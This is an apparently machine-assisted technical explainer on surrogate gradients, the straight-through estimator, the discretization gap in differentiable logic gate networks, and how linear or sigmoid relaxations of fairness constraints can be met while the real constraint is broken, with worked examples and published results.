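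They tested this with 2-bit weights and a custom derivative made of tanh-shaped pieces. On handwritten digits under gradient descent, 98.3% of the rounded weights agreed at the end of training, about the same as after changing the learning rate by 1%. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, only 68.9% agreed, compared with 75.6% for the 1% change in learning rate. Agreement was only slightly lower without the adjustments, at 67.5%, so the ImageNet result gives little support for the details of the theory. The practical conclusion still holds in this test, because the plain STE reached 69.8% validation accuracy and the custom derivative 68.8%.

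The theorem covers weights and not activations, so it doesn't contradict the large differences between derivatives in ResNet-20. A weight has a stored value that builds up over many steps, and changing the learning rate can compensate for a change in how fast it builds up. The network computes an activation afresh for each input, and the invented derivative affects how the gradients from different inputs combine. A threshold on a network's output, such as the decision to accept an applicant, works like an activation. For constraints on behaviour, the choice of derivative can therefore matter as much as it did in the ResNet-20 experiments.

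*StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disagrees even about weights. It derives a new surrogate from a wave-like approximation of the rounding function, and reports more stable training and better results than standard methods for language and image models at 2 to 4 bits. At the default setting, the surrogate's derivative is about 0.03 in the middle of each bin and rises to 1 at the edges, which meets the conditions of the equivalence theorem. The formula for α then gives about 0.11, so under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, the new surrogate should train like an ordinary STE at a ninth of the learning rate.

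Both findings could be right. The error bound in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the smallest derivative, so a minimum of 0.03 makes it hundreds of times looser than a minimum of 1, and the equivalence may fail at practical learning rates. An experiment that carefully tunes the learning rate and starting weights separately for each surrogate derivative would settle the question. Until someone has run that experiment on the network in question, the plain STE (with clipping for activations) is a reasonable default.

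### Measuring the error

An engineer can measure how far a surrogate gradient is from the true one, at least on a small copy of the model, instead of relying on theorems about other networks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means that a small step using the surrogate will raise the loss. In the opening example, the cosine is −1 for every p below 0.45 and +1 above it.

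Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, measured the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients for a network's first layer after 1, 100 and 2,000 epochs of training. The network had three hidden layers of five random binary units each, giving 32,768 joint states, few enough to compute the exact gradient. Some biased estimators systematically failed to give a positive cosine. Some unbiased ones were right on average but so noisy that many single estimates pointed the wrong way. The STE was often less accurate than the method they propose, which they attribute to the tiny layers. The STE relies on the approximation that flipping one unit hardly changes the input to the next layer, which is false when the layer has five units. A small test network can therefore make an STE look worse than it would be in a wide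 one.

For a random network too large for an exact calculation, the reference can be an unbiased estimator, such as the score-function estimator, averaged over many draws. It takes many because single estimates are noisy. In the opening example at p = 0.2, a single score-function estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around the true gradient of 0.10. With 200 draws the standard error is 0.05, and with 5,000 it is 0.01. To check the reference, one can split the draws into two halves and compute the cosine between their averages. If the cosine is low, the reference is too noisy to judge the surrogate. The surrogate gradient can also be averaged over many draws to separate its bias from its noise.

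A network without randomness needs a different reference, because the true gradient of its hard loss is zero. Yang and Aamodt describe a method that nudges all the weights θ at once by a small random vector εu, in both directions, and records the difference in the hard loss L:

```
estimate = average over u of  [ L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu) ] / (2ε) · u
```

This estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L over the nudges, so the result depends on ε. Yang and Aamodt suggest matching the smoothing that the STE already implies. If uniform noise of up to half a rounding step is added to a number before rounding, the average result is the original number, so for the identity derivative the nudges should be of that size. On a digit classifier with two layers of 2-bit weights, training with this estimate beat the STE when they averaged over enough nudges (they tried up to 7,960), but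 did much worse with only a few.

The same paper's method, FOGZO, includes a check that takes less compute and is practical for networks of any size. The check scales the STE gradient to length 1, moves the weights a short distance along it and then against it, and compares the two hard losses, which takes two forward passes. If the loss is lower after the move against the gradient, the STE's descent direction is good at that scale. The move has to be long enough to carry a fair number of weights across a rounding boundary, or the two losses will be identical.

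FOGZO corrects the STE during training by combining this check with random nudges, and its gains give a rough idea of how much the STE's errors reduce accuracy. With one fixed rounding scale for the whole network, it raised the accuracy of a small image model with 2-bit weights on 100 ImageNet classes from 62.7% to 70.1%. Letting each layer learn its own scale helped the plain STE more than correcting its direction did, raising accuracy to 72.8%. Adding FOGZO to the learned scales brought it to 72.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

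The cosine alone can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure the gradient's length. In the opening example, the cosine at p = 0.9 is 1, but the STE gradient is nine times too long. In the two-layer network of Yin and colleagues, the identity surrogate's cosine stays positive all the way to the bad minimum, but the gradient's length does not shrink. The length and the cosine are both worth logging for each layer, late in training as well as early, since oscillation tends to appear late.

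Shekhovtsov and colleagues also showed how a poor gradient direction affects a full training run by training a nine-layer random binary network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. The methods that use a relaxation lowered their relaxed losses well, but the expected loss of the actual binary network stalled or began to grow. Training was stable with an STE whose derivative matched the noise in the units, while a popular variant with a mismatched derivative diverged in two of the three data settings, despite a smaller learning rate.

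### From a lower loss to a satisfied constraint

The proofs above that an STE lowers a loss or finds a good solution all concern models with at most one hidden layer. Most assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a network of the same shape, so that a perfect solution exists. The equivalence theorem of Schoenbauer and colleagues covers networks of any size, but it shows only that two training runs stay close, not that either reaches a low loss. None of these results includes a rule that the outputs must obey.

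Even in the small models, convergence guarantees little about behaviour. The theorem for the ReLU variants allows training to end at the bad minimum, where w points opposite to w* and every hidden decision is the reverse of the correct one. Near the good solution, a hidden unit still decides wrongly on a share θ/π of inputs, where θ is the angle between w and w*, so an angle of 1.8 degrees means a 1% error rate. That error barely raises a squared loss, but it breaks a rule that permits no violations.

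The measurements carry over to constraints more easily than the theorems do, provided the engineer measures the constraint term separately. Training on an acceptance rule usually combines a task loss with a constraint term, and the task gradient may be much larger. The cosine for the combined gradient can then be close to 1 even if the constraint gradient points the wrong way. A better test is to compute the surrogate gradient of the constraint term alone, move the weights a short distance against it, and count how many people the network now accepts.

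## Converting a softly trained network to a discrete one

Training with a relaxation avoids the errors of a surrogate derivative, but it can leave a discretization gap, a difference in behavior between the trained soft network and its discrete version. The problem is clear in logic gate networks because they consist entirely of discrete choices and have no ordinary weights that further training could adjust after the conversion.

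A logic gate network is a circuit of Boolean operations such as "and" and "or". Each unit takes two bits from the previous layer and outputs one bit. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a unit can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. These circuits run very fast. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) built one that classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph in 24 nanoseconds on a reconfigurable chip, with 80% accuracy.

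### Training and conversion

The training method, which Felix Petersen and three co-authors introduced in 2022, relaxes both the signals and the choice of gate. Numbers between 0 and 1 replace the bits, and a smooth formula replaces each gate. The formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent random bits, and it agrees with the real gate whenever both inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Each unit also has 16 trainable numbers z, which a softmax turns into weights that add up to 1:

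```
"A and B"  →  a·b
"A or B"   →  a + b − a·b

wᵢ      = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
output  = Σᵢ wᵢ · gateᵢ(a, b)             # in training
output  = the gate with the largest wᵢ    # after conversion
```

Training begins by turning each image into bits with fixed thresholds. The bits pass through the layers along wires, which are random and never change in the original design. The last layer has a group of units for each class, and the class's score is the sum of its group's outputs. An ordinary classification loss compares the scores with the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the z values. After training, the software keeps the gate with the largest weight in each unit and deletes the other fifteen, so each class's score becomes the number of ones its group outputs.

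### When the largest weight belongs to the wrong gate

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a unit that converts badly, with weights of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B".

| A, B | Soft output | "A" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

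The gate nearest to the soft outputs is "A or B", which differs from them by 0.7 in total, compared with 0.9 for "A". Conversion picks "A" because it has the largest weight, 0.4. When A is 0 and B is 1, the output therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.

This happens because the 16 gates overlap. "B" and "A or B" both output 1 on the input 0, 1, but the software compares their weights separately when it picks the largest. A unit with 0.6 on "A or B", 0.3 on "A and B" and 0.1 on "A" has the same soft output as the earlier unit for every input, but it converts to "A or B". Swapping one unit for the other wouldn't change the training loss, so training doesn't favor the one that converts well.

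Rüttgers and colleagues replace the 16 numbers with four, one for each row of the table, and round each to 0 or 1 at the end. Conversion then always gives the nearest gate. Their CIFAR-10 network also needed 8.5 times fewer training steps. The nearest gate isn't always the best one for the task, because rounding treats all four rows as equally important. For example, if the input 0, 1 never occurs in the data, "A" and "A or B" work equally well.

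### Separating the gaps

A poor discrete network can have several causes. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, separates them by comparing the expected losses of four networks:

```
training gap        =  trained soft − best soft           never negative
relaxation gap      =  best soft − best discrete          never positive
discretization gap  =  converted − trained soft           either sign
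total               =  converted − best discrete          never negative
```

The relaxation gap can't be positive because every discrete network is also a soft network, one with all the weight on a single gate in each unit. Suppose the best discrete network has a loss of 0.30 and the best soft one 0.25, while training reaches 0.28 and conversion raises that to 0.33. The gaps are 0.03 from training, −0.05 from relaxation and 0.05 from conversion. They add up to 0.03, which is how much worse the converted network's loss is than that of the best discrete network.

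In practice only the discretization gap is easy to measure, because nobody knows the best soft network or the best discrete one. A discretization gap of zero means conversion did not hurt performance, but a much better discrete network may still exist.

*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) splits the discretization gap further, into a selection gap and a computation gap. The selection gap is the change from replacing each mixture with its top gate while keeping the smooth formulas. The computation gap is the change from then replacing those formulas with real Boolean gates. For example, if two pixels both have a brightness of 0.6, the smooth "and" gives 0.36, but rounding the pixels and applying a Boolean "and" gives 1. The computation gap is zero when the inputs are already bits, so networks that threshold their images first have only the selection gap.

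### Nearly certain gates are not enough

Gerlach proves that conversion can produce a discrete network that is worse than the best one available, even when training has found the best possible soft network and every unit has nearly all its weight on one gate. For any loss that meets a mild condition, there is a series of ever larger networks in which the share of each unit's weight on a single gate gets arbitrarily close to 100%, while the converted network stays worse than the best discrete one by a fixed amount.

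The proof adds up the many small weights that conversion discards. Suppose 64% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the loss is the squared error, and the network must make the same prediction for every input. The best prediction is 0.64. The network has 1,000 units, each choosing between the constant gates 0 and 1, and its output is 0.064 times the sum of the units. If every unit has 99% of its weight on 0 and 1% on 1, the sum is 10 and the output is exactly 0.64. Conversion sets every unit to 0, so the output drops to 0 and the loss rises by 0.64² = 0.4096. Setting any ten units to 1 and the rest to 0 would have added no loss. With a million units at 99.999% certainty, conversion raises the loss by the same amount.

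In this example the training and relaxation gaps are both zero, so the whole loss is a discretization gap. Looking at the gate weights wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing the converted network would.

Choosing gates at random according to their weights would do much better here. The number of ones would vary around 10, and the average extra loss would be about 0.041, a tenth of the loss from taking the largest weights. Gerlach describes a rule that fixes one gate at a time, choosing the gate with the lowest average loss over random choices for the units not yet fixed. The finished circuit's loss is guaranteed to be no higher than the average loss of the randomly chosen circuits. Computing the average loss exactly at each step is impractical because the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of unfixed units.

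The theorem shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often. It requires all the remainders to push the output in the same direction, and in a trained classifier many of them probably cancel. Adding up many remainders is realistic, though, because Petersen and colleagues compute each class score as a sum over 1,000 or more units.

### How large the gap is in trained networks

Published measurements of the accuracy lost in conversion differ widely. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 units on CIFAR-10 and report that conversion can lower accuracy by around 3%. This gap grew with depth. They then added Gumbel noise to the gate weights during training and used a straight-through estimator, so that each forward pass ran one randomly drawn gate per unit. This reduced the gap by 98%. Each training step took roughly 5% longer,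 but the network needed far fewer steps and matched the ordinary method's best discrete accuracy 4.5 times faster. The ordinary network was still improving when its 48 hours of computing time ran out.

To separate the effects of the noise and the straight-through estimator, Yousefi and colleagues also tried the noise with a soft forward pass. Noise alone narrowed the gap and sped up training. Adding the straight-through estimator narrowed the gap further but slowed training slightly.

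They explain the benefit of noise through curvature. To a first approximation, the noise adds a penalty of π²/(12τ²) times the total curvature of the loss, where τ is the temperature. This penalty favours flat regions, where switching to discrete gates changes the loss little. But the approximation holds for large τ, and its error grows like 1/τ³ as τ falls, so it is least accurate at the low temperatures where the penalty should matter most. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that the added noise has a different distribution from the errors that conversion causes.

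Other networks lose almost nothing when converted. In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) measured a gap that was noticeable early in training but below 0.1 percentage points by the end. Their best networks had only one or two layers and also learned which wires to use. Petersen and colleagues found that the gap in a much deeper CIFAR-10 network also shrank, from substantial early in training to very small late. Both groups attribute this to the units starting with spread-out weights and gradually settling on single gates.

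The difference probably comes from whether every unit trains. Yousefi and colleagues measured each unit's entropy, which is 0 if all the weight is on one gate and about 2.77 if all 16 weights are equal. In the ordinary network, 49.81% of the units, mostly in the early layers, still had entropy in the range typical of an untrained unit. They call these units "unused", but the converted circuit still contains a gate for each, and the random starting weights largely determine which gate. With noise and the straight-through estimator, 0% of the units were in that range.

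With random starting weights, very little gradient reaches the early layers. Half of the 16 gates are the negations of the other half, and if "A" and "not A" have equal weights, their effects on the output cancel. Petersen and colleagues report that the gradient shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at each gate. Even at a fifth, only about four billionths of it would remain after twelve layers. They therefore start every unit with about 90% of its weight on "A", so that it mostly passes on its first input. Without this start, the accuracy of one of their large networks fell from 84.99% to 76.18%. The baseline in *Mind the Gap* used random starting weights, so some of its large gap may come from poor training of the early layers. Training the same 12-layer network from the "A" start, without noise, would show how much of the gap does.

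The gap also depends on the data. In a smaller comparison by Yousefi and colleagues, using networks with six layers of 64,000 units, the soft and converted networks' accuracy on test images differed by 0.17 points for handwritten digits and 1.31 points for CIFAR-10. Both networks scored 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the gap appeared only on the test images.

### Whether entropy predicts the damage

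Many methods use low entropy as a sign that a unit is ready for conversion. Gerlach tested this directly on two kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The test replaced one unit's mixture with its top gate, left the rest of the network soft, and recorded how much the loss changed. Gerlach then compared that change with the unit's entropy, and also with a score that estimates the change from the gradient:

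```
score = average over examples of  (dL/da) · (a_gate − a_soft)
```

Here a is the unit's output and L is the loss. Backpropagation already computes dL/da, so the score takes little extra computation. The table shows rank correlations with the measured change, averaged over five training runs. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Layer | Compact-S: entropy | Compact-S: score | TreeLogicNet-S: entropy | TreeLogicNet-S: score |
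|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Entropy is a weak guide in the first layers and practically useless in the fourth. This makes sense because entropy measures how far a unit is from a discrete choice, not whether the rest of the network depends on that unit.

The score worked well for judging the top gate, so Gerlach also tried using it to choose among the 16 gates by taking the one with the lowest score, but this failed. Many choices that should have lowered the loss raised it, and in most layers of Compact-S the correlation was clearly negative. The score is a linear estimate, accurate only for small changes in the unit's output. The median squared change in output was 0.0000029 for switching to the top gate, but 0.42 for switching to the gates with the lowest scores.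 Picking the lowest of 16 estimates also favours gates for which the estimate is badly wrong.

Gerlach's test converts one unit at a time, so it can't detect remainders that add up across thousands of units, as they do in the theorem's example.

### The same failure in architecture search

Researchers had met this problem earlier in differentiable architecture search, which designs ordinary neural networks automatically. The search trains one large network in which every connection is a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as different convolutions, and then keeps the operation with the largest weight. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) gives evidence and theoretical arguments that the largest weight doesn't show which operation contributes most to the large network's accuracy. The paper instead measures that contribution directly. In large networks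 trained the same way, this method found better designs than the largest-weight rule.

The problem is harder for logic gates than for architecture search for two reasons. Architecture search usually retrains the chosen network, which recovers some of the lost accuracy, but Yousefi and colleagues point out that a logic gate has no weights to retrain. There are also far more choices, since conventional searches cover up to about 10¹⁸ designs, while the CIFAR-10 networks in *Mind the Gap* have about 10 to the power of 3.7 million possible circuits. Testing all 16 gates in each of three million units would take tens of millions of evaluations, so a score that takes little compute, like Gerlach's, would be useful if it could choose gates reliably.

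### Reducing the gap, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is a straight-through estimator that runs each unit's top gate in every forward pass. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) and *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) both do this for the gates and for the choice of wires. The network in training is already the final circuit, so there is no discretization gap. The gradient is biased, however, so the training gap may grow. Some gates may also never receive an update. Shah and colleagues got the most even use of the 16 gates by setting separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes, although even use doesn't by itself mean higher accuracy.

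Gradually lowering the temperature keeps the forward pass soft but brings each mixture close to a single gate by the end. It adds settings to tune, and lowering the temperature too early weakens the gradient. It isn't always necessary, since Fojcik and colleagues kept the gate temperature at 1 and still had almost no gap. When training uses Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator with a constant temperature, the value chosen matters a great deal. In *Mind the Gap*, training at a temperature of 0.25 came within 1% of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps. Training at 1 took 918,000 steps but had a slightly higher best accuracy (57.8% against 57.3%), and training at 2 never got beyond 49.0%. Kim also found that combining Gumbel noise with a straight-through estimator loses accuracy at low temperatures.

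Progressive freezing converts the network in stages during training. Wang and colleagues track the average entropy of each convolutional layer. When the first layer's entropy settles, they fix its gates permanently and continue training the other layers, then do the same for the next layer. The later layers receive binary values from then on and can adapt to them. However, a frozen gate can't change, even if further training would have led to a different one.

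Gerlach compared several schedules by the final circuit's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. CAGE, Kim's method, adapts the temperature of the gradient.

| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft training, conversion at the end | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |
| Freeze all units at one preset step | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
| Freeze each unit when its score is favourable | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |
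| Freeze each unit when its entropy settles | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 |
| Freeze each layer when its entropy settles | 64.10 | 67.67 | 60.63 |
| CAGE | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 |

Freezing all units at one preset step raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points over converting at the end, about matching Gerlach's own score-based method. The exact step hardly mattered. On Compact-S, freezing after 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 of the 600,000 steps gave accuracies between 66.17% and 66.41%. The layer-by-layer method was more sensitive to other settings. Training keeps adding new wires to Compact networks to test them, and when Gerlach stopped this once freezing began, the method's accuracy on Compact-S rose from 64.10% to 65.99%.

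For a new network, the "A" start and a single preset freezing step are sensible to try first, since both are simple and neither slows training much. With any method, it is worth converting a copy of the network at every checkpoint and testing it on held-out images. This takes one extra evaluation per checkpoint and lets the engineer choose the checkpoint with the best circuit, which may not be the one with the best soft network.

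## Relaxed constraints that are met while the real one is broken

How easily surrogate exploitation can happen depends on the choice of relaxation. Suppose a network gives ten cases a score each, a score above zero counts as a violation, and at most 40% of cases may be violations. Three common relaxations of this limit are:

```
linear:    mean of s              ≤  0
sigmoid:   mean of σ(s)           ≤  0.4
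hinge:     mean of max(0, 1 + s)  ≤  0.4
```

| Ten scores | Violations | Linear | Sigmoid | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of +1, one of −9 | 90% | 0 (passes) | 0.66 (fails) | 1.8 (fails) |
| Seven of +0.01, three of −10 | 70% | −2.99 (passes) | 0.35 (passes) | 0.71 (fails) |
| Ten of −0.5 | 0% | −0.5 (passes) | 0.38 (passes) | 0.5 (fails) |

The linear relaxation accepts the first set because a single score of −9 cancels nine violations. Scores have no lower limit, so a network could cancel 99 violations in 100 cases the same way. The sigmoid limits how much any one score can contribute, so it rejects the first set, but it accepts the second because each of the seven violations counts for only about half.

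The hinge makes the opposite error and can reject sets that satisfy the real constraint. It is at least 1 for every violation and never negative, so its mean is never below the true violation rate, and any set that passes also satisfies the real constraint. But the third set fails even though it contains no violations, because the hinge is zero only for scores of −1 or lower. A single outlier can also make a good set fail. For example, nine scores of −1 and one of +9 have a violation rate of 10% but a mean hinge of 1.

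### What a sigmoid guarantees

Seven is the largest number of violations that the sigmoid can miss here. An eighth would push the mean above 0.4, since every violation contributes more than one half:

```
σ(s/τ) > 1/2  whenever  s > 0
so   soft rate  ≥  1/2 · hard rate
and  hard rate  ≤  2 · soft rate
```

This holds at every temperature τ, because σ(0) is always one half. Sharpening the sigmoid narrows the range of scores it miscounts but doesn't improve the worst case. An engineer can guarantee at most 40% violations by setting the soft limit to 0.2. However, the ten scores of −0.5 would then fail at τ = 1 even though they meet the real constraint, which is the same error the hinge makes.

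The factor of two doesn't apply to rules that compare two rates, as many fairness rules do. If everyone in one group scores just above zero and everyone in another just below, both soft rates are about 50%, while the real rates are 100% and 0%.

### A fairness measure and its linear relaxation

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined how well relaxations work for rules of this kind. Their main measure is the difference of demographic parity (DDP), the gap between two groups' acceptance rates:

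```
DDP(f) = share of group A with f(x) > 0  −  share of group B with f(x) > 0
```

Here f(x) is the score of person x. DDP runs from −1 to 1, and the hard constraint requires its absolute value to stay within some tolerance. A second measure, for equality of opportunity, compares only people whose correct label is positive, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

The linear relaxation replaces each decision with its score, so the gap between two rates becomes the gap between two mean scores. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and three colleagues introduced it in *Fairness Constraints* (2015) as a limit on the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, note that this covariance and the gap in mean scores differ only by a constant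 factor. For a linear classifier the constraint is convex, so standard solvers handle it reliably.

Lohaus and colleagues proved that this relaxation ignores the classifier's intercept, the constant b that it adds to every score. If f(x) = g(x) + b, then

```
mean of f in A − mean of f in B  =  (mean of g in A + b) − (mean of g in B + b)
                                 =  mean of g in A − mean of g in B
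```

The intercept matters a great deal to the real rule because it decides who scores above zero. In this example with four people in each group, only the intercept changes:

| b | Scores in A | Scores in B | Gap in means | DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first classifier favours group A, the second favours group B and the third accepts everyone. All three count as perfectly fair under the relaxed constraint, so the choice between them depends only on the training loss.

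A fair classifier can also fail the relaxed constraint. In *Fairness-aware Classification*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) give one small dataset where the linear relaxation is 0 but the real difference is 0.25, and another where the real difference is 0 but the relaxation is 0.5. *Fairness Constraints* had argued that a fair boundary has a covariance near zero in a large sample. The second dataset is a counterexample, because copying it many times makes the sample large without changing either number.

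### Complex models and the fairness setting

Lohaus and colleagues then tested the linear relaxation on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the two groups are men and women. They trained on 1,000 examples. Their classifier used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, so it scored people by their similarity to individual training examples and could bend its boundary around single points. They varied the fairness tolerance and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple.

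A stricter tolerance gave a fairer classifier under strong regularization, as expected, but had no effect on DDP under weak regularization, which allows a complex model. Fairness depended mainly on the regularization strength, which was meant to control complexity.

They explain this by noting that a complex model can change its scores for a few selected examples while leaving the rest almost untouched. The linear relaxation responds strongly to a few extreme scores, so the model can easily satisfy it this way with little loss of accuracy. The real DDP hardly moves because only a few decisions change. The single score of −9 in the first set of ten has the same effect. A simple model is less able to change one score without changing many others. Plotting each group's scores before and after adding the constraint would test this explanation directly.

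They also compared simple (linear) and complex (RBF) classifiers on six datasets, requiring the relaxed difference to be exactly zero. The table shows the average size of the real DDP on test data over ten runs, without a constraint and with Zafar's relaxed constraint.

| Dataset | Simple, no constraint | Simple, relaxed constraint | Complex, no constraint | Complex, relaxed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
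| Adult (income) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dutch census (income) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Communities (violent crime) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| CelebA (smiling in photographs) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| German credit | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For the complex model on Adult, the constraint cut the relaxed difference from 0.52 to 0.02 but the real difference only from 0.21 to 0.20. Logging only the relaxed value would have made the problem look almost solved. The failure on COMPAS has a partly different cause. On test data, the complex model's relaxed difference was still 0.24, so the model had probably overfitted the constraint as well as the labels.

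Simple models don't always succeed either. On CelebA the linear classifier's real difference stayed at 0.21 although its relaxed difference was 0.02. On Adult the real difference reached 0.00, but only because the classifier gave practically everyone the same answer, with the same 24% error rate as a constant classifier. The Dutch data give better evidence for simple models, because the difference fell to 0.03 while the error rate rose only from 19% to 23%, far below the 48% error rate of a constant classifier.

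The choice of settings contributed to these failures. Lohaus and colleagues picked the regularization strength that gave the highest accuracy, which can favour complex models. When they instead picked the fairest of the reasonably accurate settings, the linear relaxations did much better and often matched the best methods, although the linear classifier still failed on CelebA. They object that selecting settings this way makes it unclear whether the relaxation or the selection produced the fairness. That may not matter to someone who only needs a fair classifier, but the improvement came from measuring the real difference on held-out data. Lohaus and colleagues' own SearchFair and a method by Cotter and colleagues both measure that difference during training, and they were more reliable with both kinds of model.

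### A bound that comes too late

Michele Donini and four colleagues, who proposed a similar linear relaxation in 2018, gave a condition under which it is close to the real measure. Lohaus and colleagues discuss the bound, which amounts to

```
|DDP|  ≤  |gap in mean scores|  +  Δ
Δ = 1/2 · ( |mean of sign(f) − f in A|  +  |mean of sign(f) − f in B| )
```

where sign(f) is +1 for an accepted person and −1 for a rejected one. Δ is small if the average score in each group is close to the average decision. In the table of intercepts, group A at b = 0 has a mean score of 0 and a mean decision of 0.5, while group B has 0 and −0.5. Δ is therefore 0.5, and the bound correctly allows a DDP of 0.5 even though the gap in mean scores is zero.

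The bound doesn't help training because Δ contains the hard decisions, so it has the same steps and flat regions as the original rule. Donini and colleagues trained with the relaxation alone and checked Δ afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues point out that by then anyone can compute the real DDP from the same decisions, without a bound. The bound would help if some class of models always had a small Δ, but it isn't clear that such a class exists.

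### Constraints that no classifier can meet

Zhang and colleagues tried to get a guarantee before training by bounding the real DDP from both sides. They got the upper bound by replacing each decision with a function that is never below it, such as the hinge max(0, 1 + s), and the lower bound by using one that is never above it, such as min(1, s). If the upper bound is at most 0.05 and the lower bound is at least −0.05, the real DDP must lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

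The two bounds are far apart. At a score of 0.5, the upper function is 1.5 and the lower one is 0.5. At a score of 3, they are 4 and 1. The gap is never less than 1, and the distance between the upper and lower bounds on DDP is the sum of one such gap for each of the two groups. The bounds are therefore always at least 2 apart, which is as wide as the full range of DDP, from −1 to 1, so no classifier on any data could meet both limits of 0.05.

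The theory allows looser limits, which depend on the most extreme differences that any classifier could produce on the data. But working through the adjustment for hinges shows that a solution can exist only if the two tolerances add up to at least the whole range of possible differences. Zhang and colleagues calculated this range for Adult as −0.967 to 0.967, so equal tolerances would each have to be at least 0.967, a limit every classifier already meets.

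Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem in another version of the method by the same team. On their own artificial dataset, with linear classifiers, no solution existed when the two tolerances were equal and at most 1.13, or when one was 0 and the other at most 1.95. The method can still be useful without its guarantee. Zhang and colleagues treated the two limits as settings to tune and reached smaller real differences than both Zafar's linear relaxation and Zafar's closer but non-convex one.

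### Sharper relaxations

A relaxation can make a constraint ineffective even when the original problem states the hard decisions exactly. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) writes each decision as a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and links it to the person's score with two inequalities. The usual relaxation lets z take any value from 0 to 1. Setting every z to one half then gives both groups a rate of 50%, whatever their scores, so the best relaxed solution is the classifier without any fairness rule.

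Their stronger relaxation adds the prediction loss to the link between z and the score. It treats a z of one half as an even mixture of a score above the threshold and a score below it, and assigns it the average of their losses. Because the loss is convex, this average is usually higher than the loss for a single score in the middle, so fractional decisions are now penalized. On artificial data, it was still hard to bring the difference below 0.07 with this relaxation.

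Other researchers give up convexity for a curve closer to the step function. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the "surrogate-fairness gap" as the real difference minus the relaxed one. It traces much of the gap to people far from the decision boundary, whose large scores dominate any relaxation without an upper limit. Bounded curves such as the sigmoid also bound the gap.

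In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) use tanh(c · max(0, s)), which is 0 for every negative score and rises towards 1 for positive ones. They showed that its overall pattern follows the real DDP more closely than the linear relaxation does. Raising c has the same trade-off as lowering a sigmoid's temperature. However, this curve can understate the DDP more than a sigmoid does when positive scores are near zero. At c = 1, a score of 0.01 counts as only 0.01 of a positive decision, compared with about half under the sigmoid.

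Khatti and colleagues measured how much the sharpness of the sigmoid matters. They required the acceptance rate of each group to be at least a fraction δ of the other group's rate. US employment guidelines use a "four-fifths rule", which corresponds to δ = 0.8. They trained a network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset and a linear model on records of law students, then compared the required δ with the achieved one. With an ordinary sigmoid, the achieved δ was far from the target. When they multiplied the sigmoid's input by 50, equivalent to a temperature of 0.02, the two values matched closely.

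The ordinary sigmoid fails because it varies too little over the range of the models' outputs. Their models output values between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 no output is more than 0.5 from the threshold. The sigmoid of the difference lies between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of any two soft rates is therefore at least 0.6, and every classifier satisfies the relaxed rule for δ = 0.6, including one that accepts only men.

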